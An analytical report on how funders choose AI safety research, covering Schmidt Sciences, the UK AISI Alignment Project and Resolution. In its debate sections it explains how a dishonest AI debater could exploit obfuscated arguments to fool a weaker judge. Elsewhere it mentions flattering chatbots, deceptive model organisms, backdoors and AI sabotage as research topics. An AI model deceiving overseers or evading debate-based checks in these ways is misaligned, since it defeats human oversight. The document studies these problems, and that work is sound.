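The reversal on methods for making models safer matters more. Companies already do a lot of training to make models behave well, so grants here are more likely to pay for work that would have happened anyway. Schmidt Sciences argues that existing methods often change only surface behaviour. A developer might train a chatbot to stop flattering people in short exchanges and find that it still does so in long ones. The programme wants to fund interventions that change what a model learns to pursue, so that the improvement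 carries over to situations outside its training. This is a plausible gap if companies mostly make surface changes, but a company with a flattering chatbot also has reason to want a deeper fix.

### No rule on capability overlap

Schmidt Sciences lists six considerations for judging proposals in 2026: fit with the agenda, scientific rigour, potential impact, feasibility, the team's expertise and cost-effectiveness. None of them mentions capability overlap. The impact criterion requires a plausible argument that the work will reduce risks from advanced AI, and a reviewer could use it to ask whether those risks would shrink without the work. But Schmidt Sciences doesn't tell reviewers to do this. It also doesn't require applicants to forecast what ordinary models will be able to do, a requirement ARIA once had.

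The closest thing to a rule is that Schmidt Sciences excludes "generic capability evaluations" with no clear link to a safety-relevant property or a decision threshold. This rules out a safety grant for, say, another mathematics benchmark. It would also exclude tests that mostly track capability, but only if they don't claim to measure anything else. The honesty test from the example would pass this rule because it claims to measure honesty. It would probably still be rejected, because Schmidt Sciences warns that benchmark proposals are uncompetitive without a credible argument for their validity. Requiring that argument may be the programme's best protection against redundant work, though Schmidt Sciences doesn't present it that way.

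Two of the research questions also come close. One is what evidence would show that an intervention had changed a model's goals and not just improved its performance in situations like those in training. The other is about amplified oversight, which means ways for a weaker supervisor to check a stronger AI. Schmidt Sciences asks when these methods constrain what a model learns to pursue "rather than merely improving supervised-task performance". Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted safety researchers to make a similar distinction. But these are suggested topics, and teams don't have to address them.

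Spillover is a particular concern with amplified oversight. In one version, two AI systems debate a hard question and a less capable judge picks the winner. If the judge's decisions are reliable, a developer can reward a model for good work on tasks that no person could mark, which may make the model more capable. The case for funding this research is still strong, because without it people may be unable to tell whether such a model's work is safe. A rule against funding research with spillover would probably exclude much of the work on amplified oversight.

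An earlier award shows that the question mattered little in practice. Caliskan's lab says its project on motivated reasoning aims to make models' reasoning more accurate, fairer, more transparent and better aligned with safety. More accurate reasoning is close to the definition of general capability. The project may still be worth funding, but the call gave reviewers no reason to count this against it.

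### Two narrower calls with stricter rules

Schmidt Sciences' separate pilot programme on interpretability offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for detecting and reducing deception by language models. It defines deceptive behaviour broadly, including selective omission and putting agreeableness ahead of the truth, so Model Q would qualify. The programme excludes work such as improving the accuracy of a model's reasoning or drawing out its hidden capabilities, unless the researchers also assess the effect on deception.

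Schmidt Sciences also wants winning tools to outperform methods that don't need access to a model's weights. Suppose a detector that reads a model's internal activity catches 80% of its lies, and a second model catches 78% by reading the conversation. The detector works, but it adds only two percentage points to what was possible without it. This comparison covers only existing tools, so it doesn't show whether the detector will still be useful on next year's models. Schmidt Sciences said it was interested in negative results too, including evidence that ordinary training consistently beats methods that draw on interpretability.

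The rule on capability is clearest in a joint call on the risks of many AI agents interacting. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million from a group that also includes Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, Google.org and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that studies cooperation between AI systems. The money is for realistic test environments, research on how networks of agents behave and fail, secure identity and reputation systems, and ways to monitor and control large groups of agents. Schmidt Sciences manages the applications.

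The "Capability advancement" entry in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes work aimed mainly at making agents more capable without a clear safety motivation. A proposal is out of scope "regardless of framing" if it mainly offers better performance on some task, with safety as an afterthought.

Suppose a team proposes to train 50 purchasing agents to negotiate with each other and close 20% more deals, with an added chapter on whether the agents colluded. The rule would exclude that proposal. It would allow a proposal to detect collusion among the same agents, even if the detector also helped them close more deals. Like the National Science Foundation's clause, the rule restricts a project's main purpose but not its side effects. It is easier to apply, though, because reviewers can usually tell from a proposal what its main contribution is, whereas the foundation's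 reviewers had to guess how much of a safety gain would come from better accuracy.

The joint call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, also has a criterion that Schmidt Sciences' own call lacks. The funders ask whether a clear market, coordination or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. Applicants therefore have to argue that their own research is neglected, rather than rely on the funder's general view that safety science is neglected. Commercial product development is out of scope for the same reason.

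Neither rule applies to the programme's largest grants. Schmidt Sciences also joined the UK institute's Alignment Project in July 2025. It planned to announce the winners of its main 2026 call and its interpretability pilot in summer 2026, but in September the main programme's page still listed only the 47 projects from the first two rounds. The funders of the multi-agent call planned to choose their winners in the autumn.

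## What did the UK Alignment Project choose to fund, and what does company money change?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project and has used it mainly to bring people from other fields, such as mathematics and economics, into alignment research. ARIA and Schmidt Sciences support the project, and a large share of its money comes from companies that build or host advanced AI.

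### 800 applications, 60 grants

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. It offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits, and venture capital for start-ups, according to the UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" but gave no spending figures.

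By February 2026 new backers had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 applications, with winners from eight countries. If the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, the average award was £450,000, though some of that total may be computing credits.

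The UK AI Security Institute planned a second round for summer 2026 but did not open one. By August it was telling applicants, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Why complexity theorists and economists?

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out the two questions behind the institute's agenda. How can people stop AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security, even when the systems try to do them? And how can people design systems that don't try to?

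It then broke these into questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The areas include complexity theory, economics and game theory, learning theory, cognitive science, cryptography, benchmark design and AI control, which covers ways to restrict and monitor models that nobody can trust.

In a post presenting the agenda on the forum LessWrong, The Alignment Project's organisers said they had deliberately picked areas that "the AI safety community currently underrates". Their claim is about safety researchers' priorities, not what companies pay for. The agenda also reflects its writers' own work, since many of its questions concern debate between AI systems, a method that Irving helped invent. The institute warned applicants not to read extra detail as a sign of extra importance.

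Complexity theory studies how much time, memory or communication a problem requires. It is relevant because many plans for safe AI have people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks when such supervision can work, when it is provably impossible, and how large its errors can be. A proof of impossibility could save a developer from relying on a method that can't work. One of its questions is whether anyone can detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, before somebody uses it.

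Economists already study how to deal with someone who knows more than you do and wants something different. Suppose a shop owner pays a salesperson 10% of takings without knowing what sales tactics they might use. Any tactic that earns the salesperson £100 earns the owner £900, so the owner is protected against tactics nobody anticipated. The economist Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that under certain conditions this kind of contract is the best an uninformed employer can offer.

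One of those conditions is that the worker can't seriously harm the employer, for instance through sabotage. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* raises the question of what arrangement is best without that condition, since an AI system might be capable of sabotage. The institute wants methods that keep working as AI develops unexpected capabilities. Whether a method will last is a separate question from whether the safety problem would go away by itself.

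Learning theory studies what a system learns from its training examples. Given the sequence 2, 4, 8, one learner might assume the numbers double and predict 16. Another might use the formula $n^2 - n + 2$, which also gives 2, 4 and 8, and predict 14. We can't tell from the examples which rule a learner has adopted. Similarly, a model that behaves well throughout training may have learned a rule that makes it behave badly elsewhere. The institute wants to know which features of training favour one rule over another.

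UK AISI's *Learning Theory* contains the agenda's clearest suggestion of a gap in company research. AI companies work hard to filter their training data, but the institute thinks they mainly want to reduce prediction errors quickly, not to understand what models learn from each part of the data. A company would have some reason to pay for that understanding, since it would help with product quality as well as safety.

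### Debate with a weaker judge

Debate is a good example of how theory leads this kind of research. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner, which is rewarded in training. Its proponents hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

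Suppose a company has 1,024 receipts and an AI claims that they add up to £5 million. The judge doesn't have time to add them. The AI must give a total for each half of the pile, say £2.6 million and £2.4 million, and the judge checks that these add up to £5 million. An opposing AI then picks the half it thinks is wrong, and the first AI must split that half in the same way. After ten rounds one receipt is left, and the judge reads it.

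If the £5 million total is false, at least one of the two halves must be wrong at each split, and an opponent that can add will find it. If the total is true, an honest AI gives the true figure every time, and the opponent can't find an error. The judge checks ten small sums and one receipt. With a million receipts, the judge would check only 20 sums and one receipt.

Complexity theory shows how far this idea can go in principle. Suppose the judge's working time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A single AI can convince this judge of any answer that has a short, checkable proof, such as a completed sudoku. Problems with such proofs form the class NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve when its memory is limited in the same way but its time is not.

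The reason is that a debate has the structure of a game with alternating moves. The first debater can win if

$$\exists a_1\ \forall b_1\ \exists a_2\ \forall b_2 \ldots\ \text{such that } J(q, a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the first debater's statements, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are its opponent's replies, and $J = 1$ means that the judge sides with the first debater. The symbol $\exists$ means "there is". The formula means that the first debater has an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, it can make a further statement, and so on, until the judge is convinced. A proof from a single AI is the same formula with only the first $\exists$. Every problem in PSPACE can be written in the alternating form. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

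This result is about ideal play. It allows the debaters unlimited computing power and assumes that the judge never makes a mistake.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit this limit. They called the problem obfuscated arguments.

Suppose an AI in a debate falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The number must then have a factor no larger than its square root, but the AI says there is none in the lower half of that range and none in the upper half. Its opponent learns from a quick mathematical test that the number isn't prime, so one of those two statements must be false. But the test doesn't reveal the factor, and finding it is far harder, so the opponent can only guess which half to challenge. Each challenge halves the range, and the opponent would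 have to guess correctly about 1,000 times in a row. One wrong guess moves the debate to a range with no factor, and the dishonest AI wins.

The judge can't solve this by believing an opponent who says, "There is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it," because a dishonest opponent could say that about every true argument. In this example the judge could also run the quick test, but harder questions may not have one.

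### The proposed repair

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate*. One AI, the prover, still breaks its claim into steps, but the other, the estimator, now gives a probability that each step is true instead of having to pick out the false one. The prover must then choose one of those probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step until it reaches something the judge can check.

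In the prime-number example, suppose the prover divides the range into 1,024 pieces and the factor is equally likely to be in any of them. The estimator gives each statement "there is no factor in this piece" a probability of 99.9%. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't show that any of these estimates is badly wrong. If the judge treats the steps as independent, the chance that all 1,024 statements are true is $0.999^{1024}$, or about 36%, so the prover fails to establish its claim without the estimator having to find the flaw.

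But a dishonest estimator can also exploit this. If the number is prime, the estimator can still give each step a 99.9% probability. The honest prover can object that the probability should be 100%, but it gains almost nothing by correcting one step by a tenth of a percentage point, so a true argument fails.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. The proof that the number is prime isn't stable, because it needs all 1,024 steps. By contrast, if nine independent laboratories test a water sample and each is right 90% of the time, the majority will be right 99.9% of the time. If the estimator lowers each laboratory's figure to 85%, the majority's figure falls only to 99.4%, so the conclusion doesn't change much.

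That depends on the laboratories being independent. If all nine used the same faulty chemical, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than one result. An AI could produce many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source, and the institute made this a separate research question. Human judges pose a similar problem because they tend to share biases.

On paper, the repair is a real advance: when both AI systems play their best strategies, the prover's claims are correct most of the time. But UK AISI lists many gaps:

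- The estimator needs more computing power than the prover.
- The proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on a method that takes exponential time, which would be hopelessly slow for large problems.
- The prover has to be able to estimate probabilities accurately.
- Most real arguments have at least one unstable step, and the proof unrealistically assumes that everyone knows where those steps are.
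- If a question has no perfect answer, the proof guarantees nothing about the result.

The guarantee also applies only if training brings the AI systems close to their best strategies, and it allows a small rate of error. At an error rate of one in 1,000, an AI that makes a million decisions would get 1,000 wrong. That might be fine for most work, but much less so if one mistake could be disastrous or if the AI can choose where to make its mistakes.

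ARIA's proofs are about what a controller will do in a modelled environment. These proofs are about a training method, and they establish less about any particular AI system trained with it. But they might apply to chatbots, for which nobody can write a full specification.

This may never work in practice. Resolution, an organisation that Irving now helps to lead, calls debate "useless" if practical training can't reach the safe outcome that the theory predicts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, told Irving in August 2026 that he thought aligning superintelligent AI was beyond current human institutions. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

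Even so, the list of gaps shows why the institute liked this line of work. A complexity theorist who has never trained a neural network can try to show that the estimator's extra computing power is unnecessary. That makes it easier for new people to join the field, and a grant that brings in someone new is more likely to support work that would not otherwise happen than a grant that pays an alignment researcher to continue.

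### What the money went to

UK AISI described three of the 60 projects in detail. One brings in the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information shape people's choices. They will model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and whether designers could influence that behaviour by deciding what the system remembers and forgets. Employers can't make workers forget, so this may offer a new way to control an agent. There is also a good case that the funding was additional, because economists of their standing had plenty of other subjects to work on.

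Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for *Scientist AI*, a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and the designers want the checker to have as few goals of its own as possible. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and had won one of Schmidt Sciences' first grants. The institute had said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment, but its announcement didn't mention how it handled this one. As with his Schmidt grant, his prominence weakens the case that the work wouldn't have been funded otherwise.

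The third project, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, aims to make training more predictable. Today's training methods produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein helped develop a method whose results follow a known probability distribution, and the team will test whether it can steer training towards better-aligned models.

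The team will also test whether a change to the model's design can "speed up convergence and improve performance". Any AI company would want faster training and better performance, so this is a clear example of possible spillover. The research may still be worth funding, because if people could predict how a model will turn out, they might avoid dangerous ones altogether. But the institute listed the performance gain as something the project would test, and didn't discuss whether it was a drawback.

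### Did reviewers consider overlap or neglect?

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists the five criteria the institute used to score applications. A proposal had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and its team and budget had to be likely to deliver. It had to pass all five criteria, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

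Neither document mentions capability gains, dual use or what AI companies already do. The agenda's sections on complexity theory, economics and learning theory have no rules on these points either, although the learning theory section describes some of the companies' methods.

| What a funder might ask | The closest the institute came |
|---|---|
| Would the work make AI more capable? | No question or rule |
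| Could people misuse the results? | No question or rule; its checks on applicants covered legal status, finances and fraud |
| Do companies already do this research? | Proposals should be original and could fill "gaps in existing knowledge" |
| Would the research happen without the grant? | Applicants had to justify why they needed the institute's money |

The last requirement was weaker than it looks, because applicants had only 200 words to explain their whole budget, and most people who need money can explain why. The institute set a stronger test for its separate Challenge Fund, which sought research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to UK AISI's *Grants*. It left that wording out of the Alignment Project, which opened less than five months later.

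The requirement that projects be actionable works against choosing neglected research. An actionable project should take account of "industry or regulatory needs", which makes sense for a funder that wants developers to use the results. But the closer a project is to what industry needs, the more likely industry would have paid for it. The institute also suggested that applicants look for ideas in lists of research problems from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research. A company's list may include both problems it is working on and problems it would like others to solve because it won't, so a reviewer would need to know which is which.

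The institute's own researchers, called Research Sponsors, made the largest cut when they reviewed the first applications, reducing more than 800 to 101. Each shortlisted team then worked with a sponsor to improve its proposal. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the final versions, and a selection board made the decisions. This protected the last stage from sponsors who might favour a team they had helped, but the institute's researchers had already turned down about seven in eight applicants, using an agenda they had largely written.

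### Who pays?

| Kind of backer | Names | Amounts announced |
|---|---|---|
| AI and cloud companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services | OpenAI £5.6 million; Amazon up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Public and research bodies | UK AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, CIFAR (a Canadian research organisation) | No separate figures |
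| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | No separate figures |

OpenAI's gift is about a fifth of the £27 million total and nearly half of the £12 million that new backers added. If Amazon's credits count towards the total, OpenAI and Amazon supplied up to 39% of it. Anthropic and Amazon were backers at the launch. The UK government announced OpenAI and Microsoft in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but gave no figure for Microsoft.

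Companies can have reason to help pay for research that each would neglect on its own. In the earlier example, a safety project cost £10 million and a single company could expect only £6 million back, so it would refuse. If four companies would each gain £6 million, each could pay £2.5 million and come out ahead. They may fail to arrange this themselves because each would rather let the other three pay. A public fund makes it easier to share the cost.

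OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives a different reason. The company says that AI laboratories are best placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, but that in many other kinds of inquiry, including conceptual and theoretical work, they "do not retain a comparative advantage". It also wants some research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working as AI improves.

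This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI does less theory than it thinks the field needs. It doesn't show that OpenAI couldn't do more, since Irving and his colleagues came up with debate while working there. The company also gains if the public accepts this division of labour, because others then pay for most of the theory.

The gift may also be partly about reputation. DIGIT, a technology news site, called £27 million "a rounding error" next to the sums going into AI development and noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. A valuation isn't money a company can spend, but a company that large could afford to give $7.5 million for almost any reason, so the gift is weak evidence of how much it values the research.

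The gift probably changed what got funded. OpenAI says it let the institute fund more projects that experts had already reviewed. At the average award, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. Without the gift, those projects would probably have gone unfunded in this round, assuming the other backers had given the same amounts.

### Can the fund stay independent?

The institute tests models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, and tells potential recruits that it has "priority access to top models". It now also relies on those companies for part of its grant budget. Even if nobody interferes, an official planning the next round might avoid topics that would annoy a major donor.

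OpenAI says its money creates no new selection process and doesn't "influence the existing process". This is convincing for the first round, because the institute had published its agenda and criteria more than six months before OpenAI joined, and the proposals had already gone through expert review. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant. The fund would still have had about £21 million without OpenAI's money, so the company couldn't have closed it by threatening to leave.

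The reply is less useful for later rounds, when the institute would know who its donors were before choosing its topics. It also doesn't apply to Anthropic and Amazon, which were already backers when the agenda came out. The guidance allowed each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria", but the institute didn't publish those criteria or say which funders used them. Quite possibly no company scored any applications, but outsiders can't check.

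Zico Kolter's position is also awkward because he sits on both OpenAI's board and the panel of advisers who guide the fund's direction. He was an adviser before OpenAI gave any money, so his seat wasn't a result of the gift, but from February 2026 he had a role at both the donor and the fund. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, although Google isn't among the backers.

Grant terms could matter more than the choice of topics. The institute said it would decide publication restrictions case by case, depending on who was paying, and told applicants to check with their funder before releasing results. It mainly had venture capital in mind, since investors may want to keep commercial information private. Even so, a rule letting all academic grantees publish freely would have removed a reasonable worry with little downside. Grantees keep their intellectual property, but the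 Alignment Project gets a free licence that it can pass on to others, which could help results reach the public and presumably the companies too.

The agenda is somewhat reassuring because company money didn't keep out questions whose answers could embarrass a developer. Anthropic was already a backer when the institute published these questions. One is which problems provably can't be made safe by having AI systems check other AI systems, a kind of oversight several companies hope to rely on.

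### The organisers set up on their own

In June 2026 Irving and several members of the institute's alignment team, which had run the fund, joined researchers from the non-profit Timaeus to start a large research organisation, now called Resolution. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461* under the organisation's original name, Sequent. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and had spoken for the company when the Alignment Project began. The departures may help explain why the institute dropped its second round, but neither organisation made that connection in its announcement.

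The founders considered joining an AI company and decided against it, partly because they wanted to be able to raise the alarm publicly if they found only obstacles. Resolution also argues that most safety research in the companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental, and that researchers who join to do something different tend to get drawn into urgent work. This is a more direct claim of company neglect than the founders made in the fund's agenda. Irving worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, so they have seen the companies from the inside, but they also had to justify starting a new organisation.

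Coefficient Giving agreed to fund Resolution within six weeks. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says $108 million comes up front and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift, $160 million is about £119 million, more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling the grant the funder's biggest for technical AI safety.

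So by July 2026 theoretical alignment research was much less short of money than it had been a year earlier, when the institute called it underrated. It may now be shorter of people than of money. Resolution admits that the field lacks experienced researchers and that its own hiring could make this worse for other groups. Another round of the Alignment Project would therefore probably add most by repeating what it did with the economists, and least by paying people whom Resolution wants to hire.

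For now, Resolution's money comes only from Coefficient Giving, so it does not depend directly on AI companies. But it aims to raise more once its methods have shown success, and it thinks a lot of new philanthropic money may soon become available through the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's initial public offering. Much of that money would probably come from donors with a stake in the companies, even if the companies gave nothing.

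## Do AI companies in fact neglect these areas?

ARIA, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute said the areas they chose were short of money or attention, but none gave figures. Outsiders can test the claim by counting what companies publish, asking specialists and comparing budgets, though each method misses a lot.

### What companies publish

Delaney and colleagues collected papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked at the company. They found 80 papers and put each into a single category.

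Thirty-one papers were about making better use of human feedback in training, and 19 were about interpretability. Ten were about robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile), and nine were about safety evaluations. Only two were about safety by design, which includes mathematical guarantees. None were about the risks of AI systems interacting or about controlling models that nobody can trust.

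Delaney and colleagues also asked whether companies would have reason to do more. They expected three categories to stay neglected:

- Safety by design takes years to pay off, and the first systems it produces may be less capable than ordinary ones.
- Multi-agent safety deals with failures that are hard to blame on any one company.
- In research on "model organisms", scientists deliberately build a model with a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it. A company that demonstrates how its products could be unsafe may invite regulation, and a court may be more likely to find it negligent after an accident.

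A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), reached a different result. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and used an AI model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. After adjustment for shared authorship, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so by that measure universities neglect safety more than companies do.

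Strauss and colleagues found neglect mostly in areas that the four programmes weren't aiming at. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Companies published about 9 papers on medical uses, and universities published 53. Of the four funders, Schmidt Sciences came closest to these areas, with a 2024 plan to test the weaknesses that keep language models out of health care and education.

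### What the counts miss

Companies keep some research private because a rival or a hostile government might use it, or sometimes because nobody wants to spend the time writing it up. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness papers were especially likely to stay private, because a description of a defence can help an attacker get around it. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. If so, a count of published papers would make neglect appear to be growing even though the researchers were doing as much work as before.

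The results also depend on the search rules. Google DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents, but the 2024 count excluded it, partly because its title lacked the search keywords. The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety was therefore weaker evidence of neglect than it seemed.

Broad categories can also hide neglect. Debate between AI systems, which the UK institute wanted theorists to study, belongs to human feedback, the largest category, with 31 papers. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the practical end of that category, such as rating chatbot answers, and to leave speculative methods like debate alone because they would take years to become useful. A funder who saw only the number of papers might conclude that the whole area was crowded.

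Both counts are also old for a fast-moving field. They provide some evidence about the situation when the programmes began, but much less about December 2026.

### What specialists would fund

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank behind the 2024 count, also surveyed researchers about priorities (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025, *Expert Survey*). It invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025, each rating only areas in fields they knew.

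The researchers rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. Research on evaluation methods, for example, averaged 4.14 for importance and 4.20 for progress, for a score of 17.4.

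Seventy-six of the areas received enough ratings to be ranked. The table shows the entries closest to what the four programmes fund, next to the 2024 paper counts.

| Area | Company papers, out of 80 | Nearest entries among the 76 ranked areas |
|---|---|---|
| Formal guarantees | 2, for all safety by design | Verifiable and robust AI architectures 45th; formal verification 54th |
| Science of evaluation | 9, for all safety evaluations | Evaluation methods 14th; theory of evaluation 24th; robustness of evaluations 25th |
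| Alignment theory | No separate count | Debate 32nd; how training algorithms favour some solutions over others 75th |
| Robustness | 10 | Estimating uncertainty 35th; defence against jailbreaks 51st; resistance to small hostile changes in inputs 65th |

This evidence best supports Schmidt Sciences' choice. The specialists generally preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory, and the top five included tests of whether AI can help with weapons, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Schmidt Sciences had excluded some of that work in 2024.

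The ranking is shaky, though. Only three or four people rated the top-ranked area, and different groups rated different areas, so a group that scored generously could push its own field up the list. The $10 million test also suits a grant round like Schmidt Sciences' first one better than ARIA's £59 million programme, which was meant to do something a small sum couldn't.

The averages also hide a split over verifiable architectures, the area on which the specialists disagreed most. Twelve people rated its importance, with an average of 3.92 and a variance of 2.63. Only two sets of whole-number ratings fit those figures. In both, eight or nine people gave it a high rating of 4 or 5, three or four gave it a low rating of 1 or 2, and nobody was neutral. If the majority is right, this work looks like a better bet than its 45th place suggests.

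The survey had no question about which areas companies neglect. The closest evidence came from free-form comments, where five of the 31 people who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities said that a lack of money for talented staff was the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that this work was underfunded relative to its importance, even though companies were already doing it.

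### Comparing the money

The four programmes total roughly $155 million at the exchange rate from OpenAI's gift: about $21 million from the National Science Foundation, $79 million from ARIA, up to $20 million from Schmidt Sciences' first two rounds and $36 million for the Alignment Project. This total counts some money twice, since ARIA and Schmidt Sciences support the Alignment Project, and leaves out Schmidt Sciences' 2026 grants, for which there is no total.

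The four programmes' $155 million is very little compared with what companies spend on research. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. The $155 million would cover about 11 days of that spending. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, or about $1,800 for each dollar in the four programmes.

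The relevant comparison is with what companies spend on safety, which they don't publish. Epoch AI divides Anthropic's costs into computing for research, other computing, and a remainder that includes staff, with no separate line for safety. Gan reports that in one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing costs are for uses other than serving paying customers, but that includes research of every kind. The 5% safety share in Gan's model is an assumption, so it can't replace the missing figures.

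The best-known public commitment doesn't do much to answer this question either. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. The pledge didn't cover computing power the company bought later, and within about a year OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the work.

Staff numbers are another rough guide. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people at $500,000 each (both figures are guesses), the companies would spend $150 million a year on them, about as much as the four programmes will spend in total over several years.

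Companies can spend a tiny part of their budgets on safety and still spend far more on it than the four programmes do. If OpenAI had put just 1% of its 2024 research computing budget into safety, that would have been $50 million, not counting salaries. So a funder can't show that a particular area is neglected just by pointing to the overall imbalance between capability and safety spending.

The companies could certainly afford more safety research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of the company's share filing, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for all four programmes more than 800 times. If Anthropic leaves some safety research undone, the reason is something other than a shortage of cash, perhaps that it expects too little benefit, lacks the staff, or doubts the research will work.

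### Neglected, or just unpromising?

That last possibility is a serious problem for funders who look for gaps. Delaney and colleagues warned that their count alone wasn't enough to identify good grants, since it didn't measure how promising each approach was.

Suppose there are 100 possible areas of safety research and 30 of them are promising. Suppose also that companies neglect 40% of the promising areas, because they can't capture the benefit, and 80% of the others, because they can see that the work probably won't succeed. Companies would then neglect 12 promising areas and 56 unpromising ones. A funder who picked a neglected area at random would have an 18% chance of finding a promising one, compared with 30% if it picked at random from all 100.

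If independent specialists approve 9 of the 12 promising areas and wrongly approve 14 of the 56 others, the funder's chance of picking a promising area from those approved rises to 39%. The funder might also accept lower odds for a larger reward. Delaney and colleagues thought funders should often back ideas that will probably fail but would make a huge difference if they worked.

Organisations with no product to sell can also avoid an area. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, was once a leading supporter of agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation mathematically. By 2024 it had moved away from this work because it was "increasingly pessimistic" that the research would produce significant results in time. The usual economic argument about copying and profits can't explain that decision. But the institute's doubts were about timing,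 so they count less against research that could finish within a few years.

### A verdict on each area

Companies probably did neglect formal guarantees when ARIA started. They published almost nothing on the subject and had little incentive to do more. But the specialists' scores and the published criticisms suggest that doubt about the idea was part of the reason, as ARIA itself said. Delaney and colleagues noted that ARIA's £59 million meant the area would get plenty of attention whatever companies did, so it would be less neglected when the next funder arrived.

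Companies have since started on part of this area by training models on formal proofs. But that doesn't necessarily produce better ways to write and audit specifications, and companies have less reason to develop those for power grids or hospitals than for their own software. Work on specifications is probably still neglected, though the counts are too old to confirm this.

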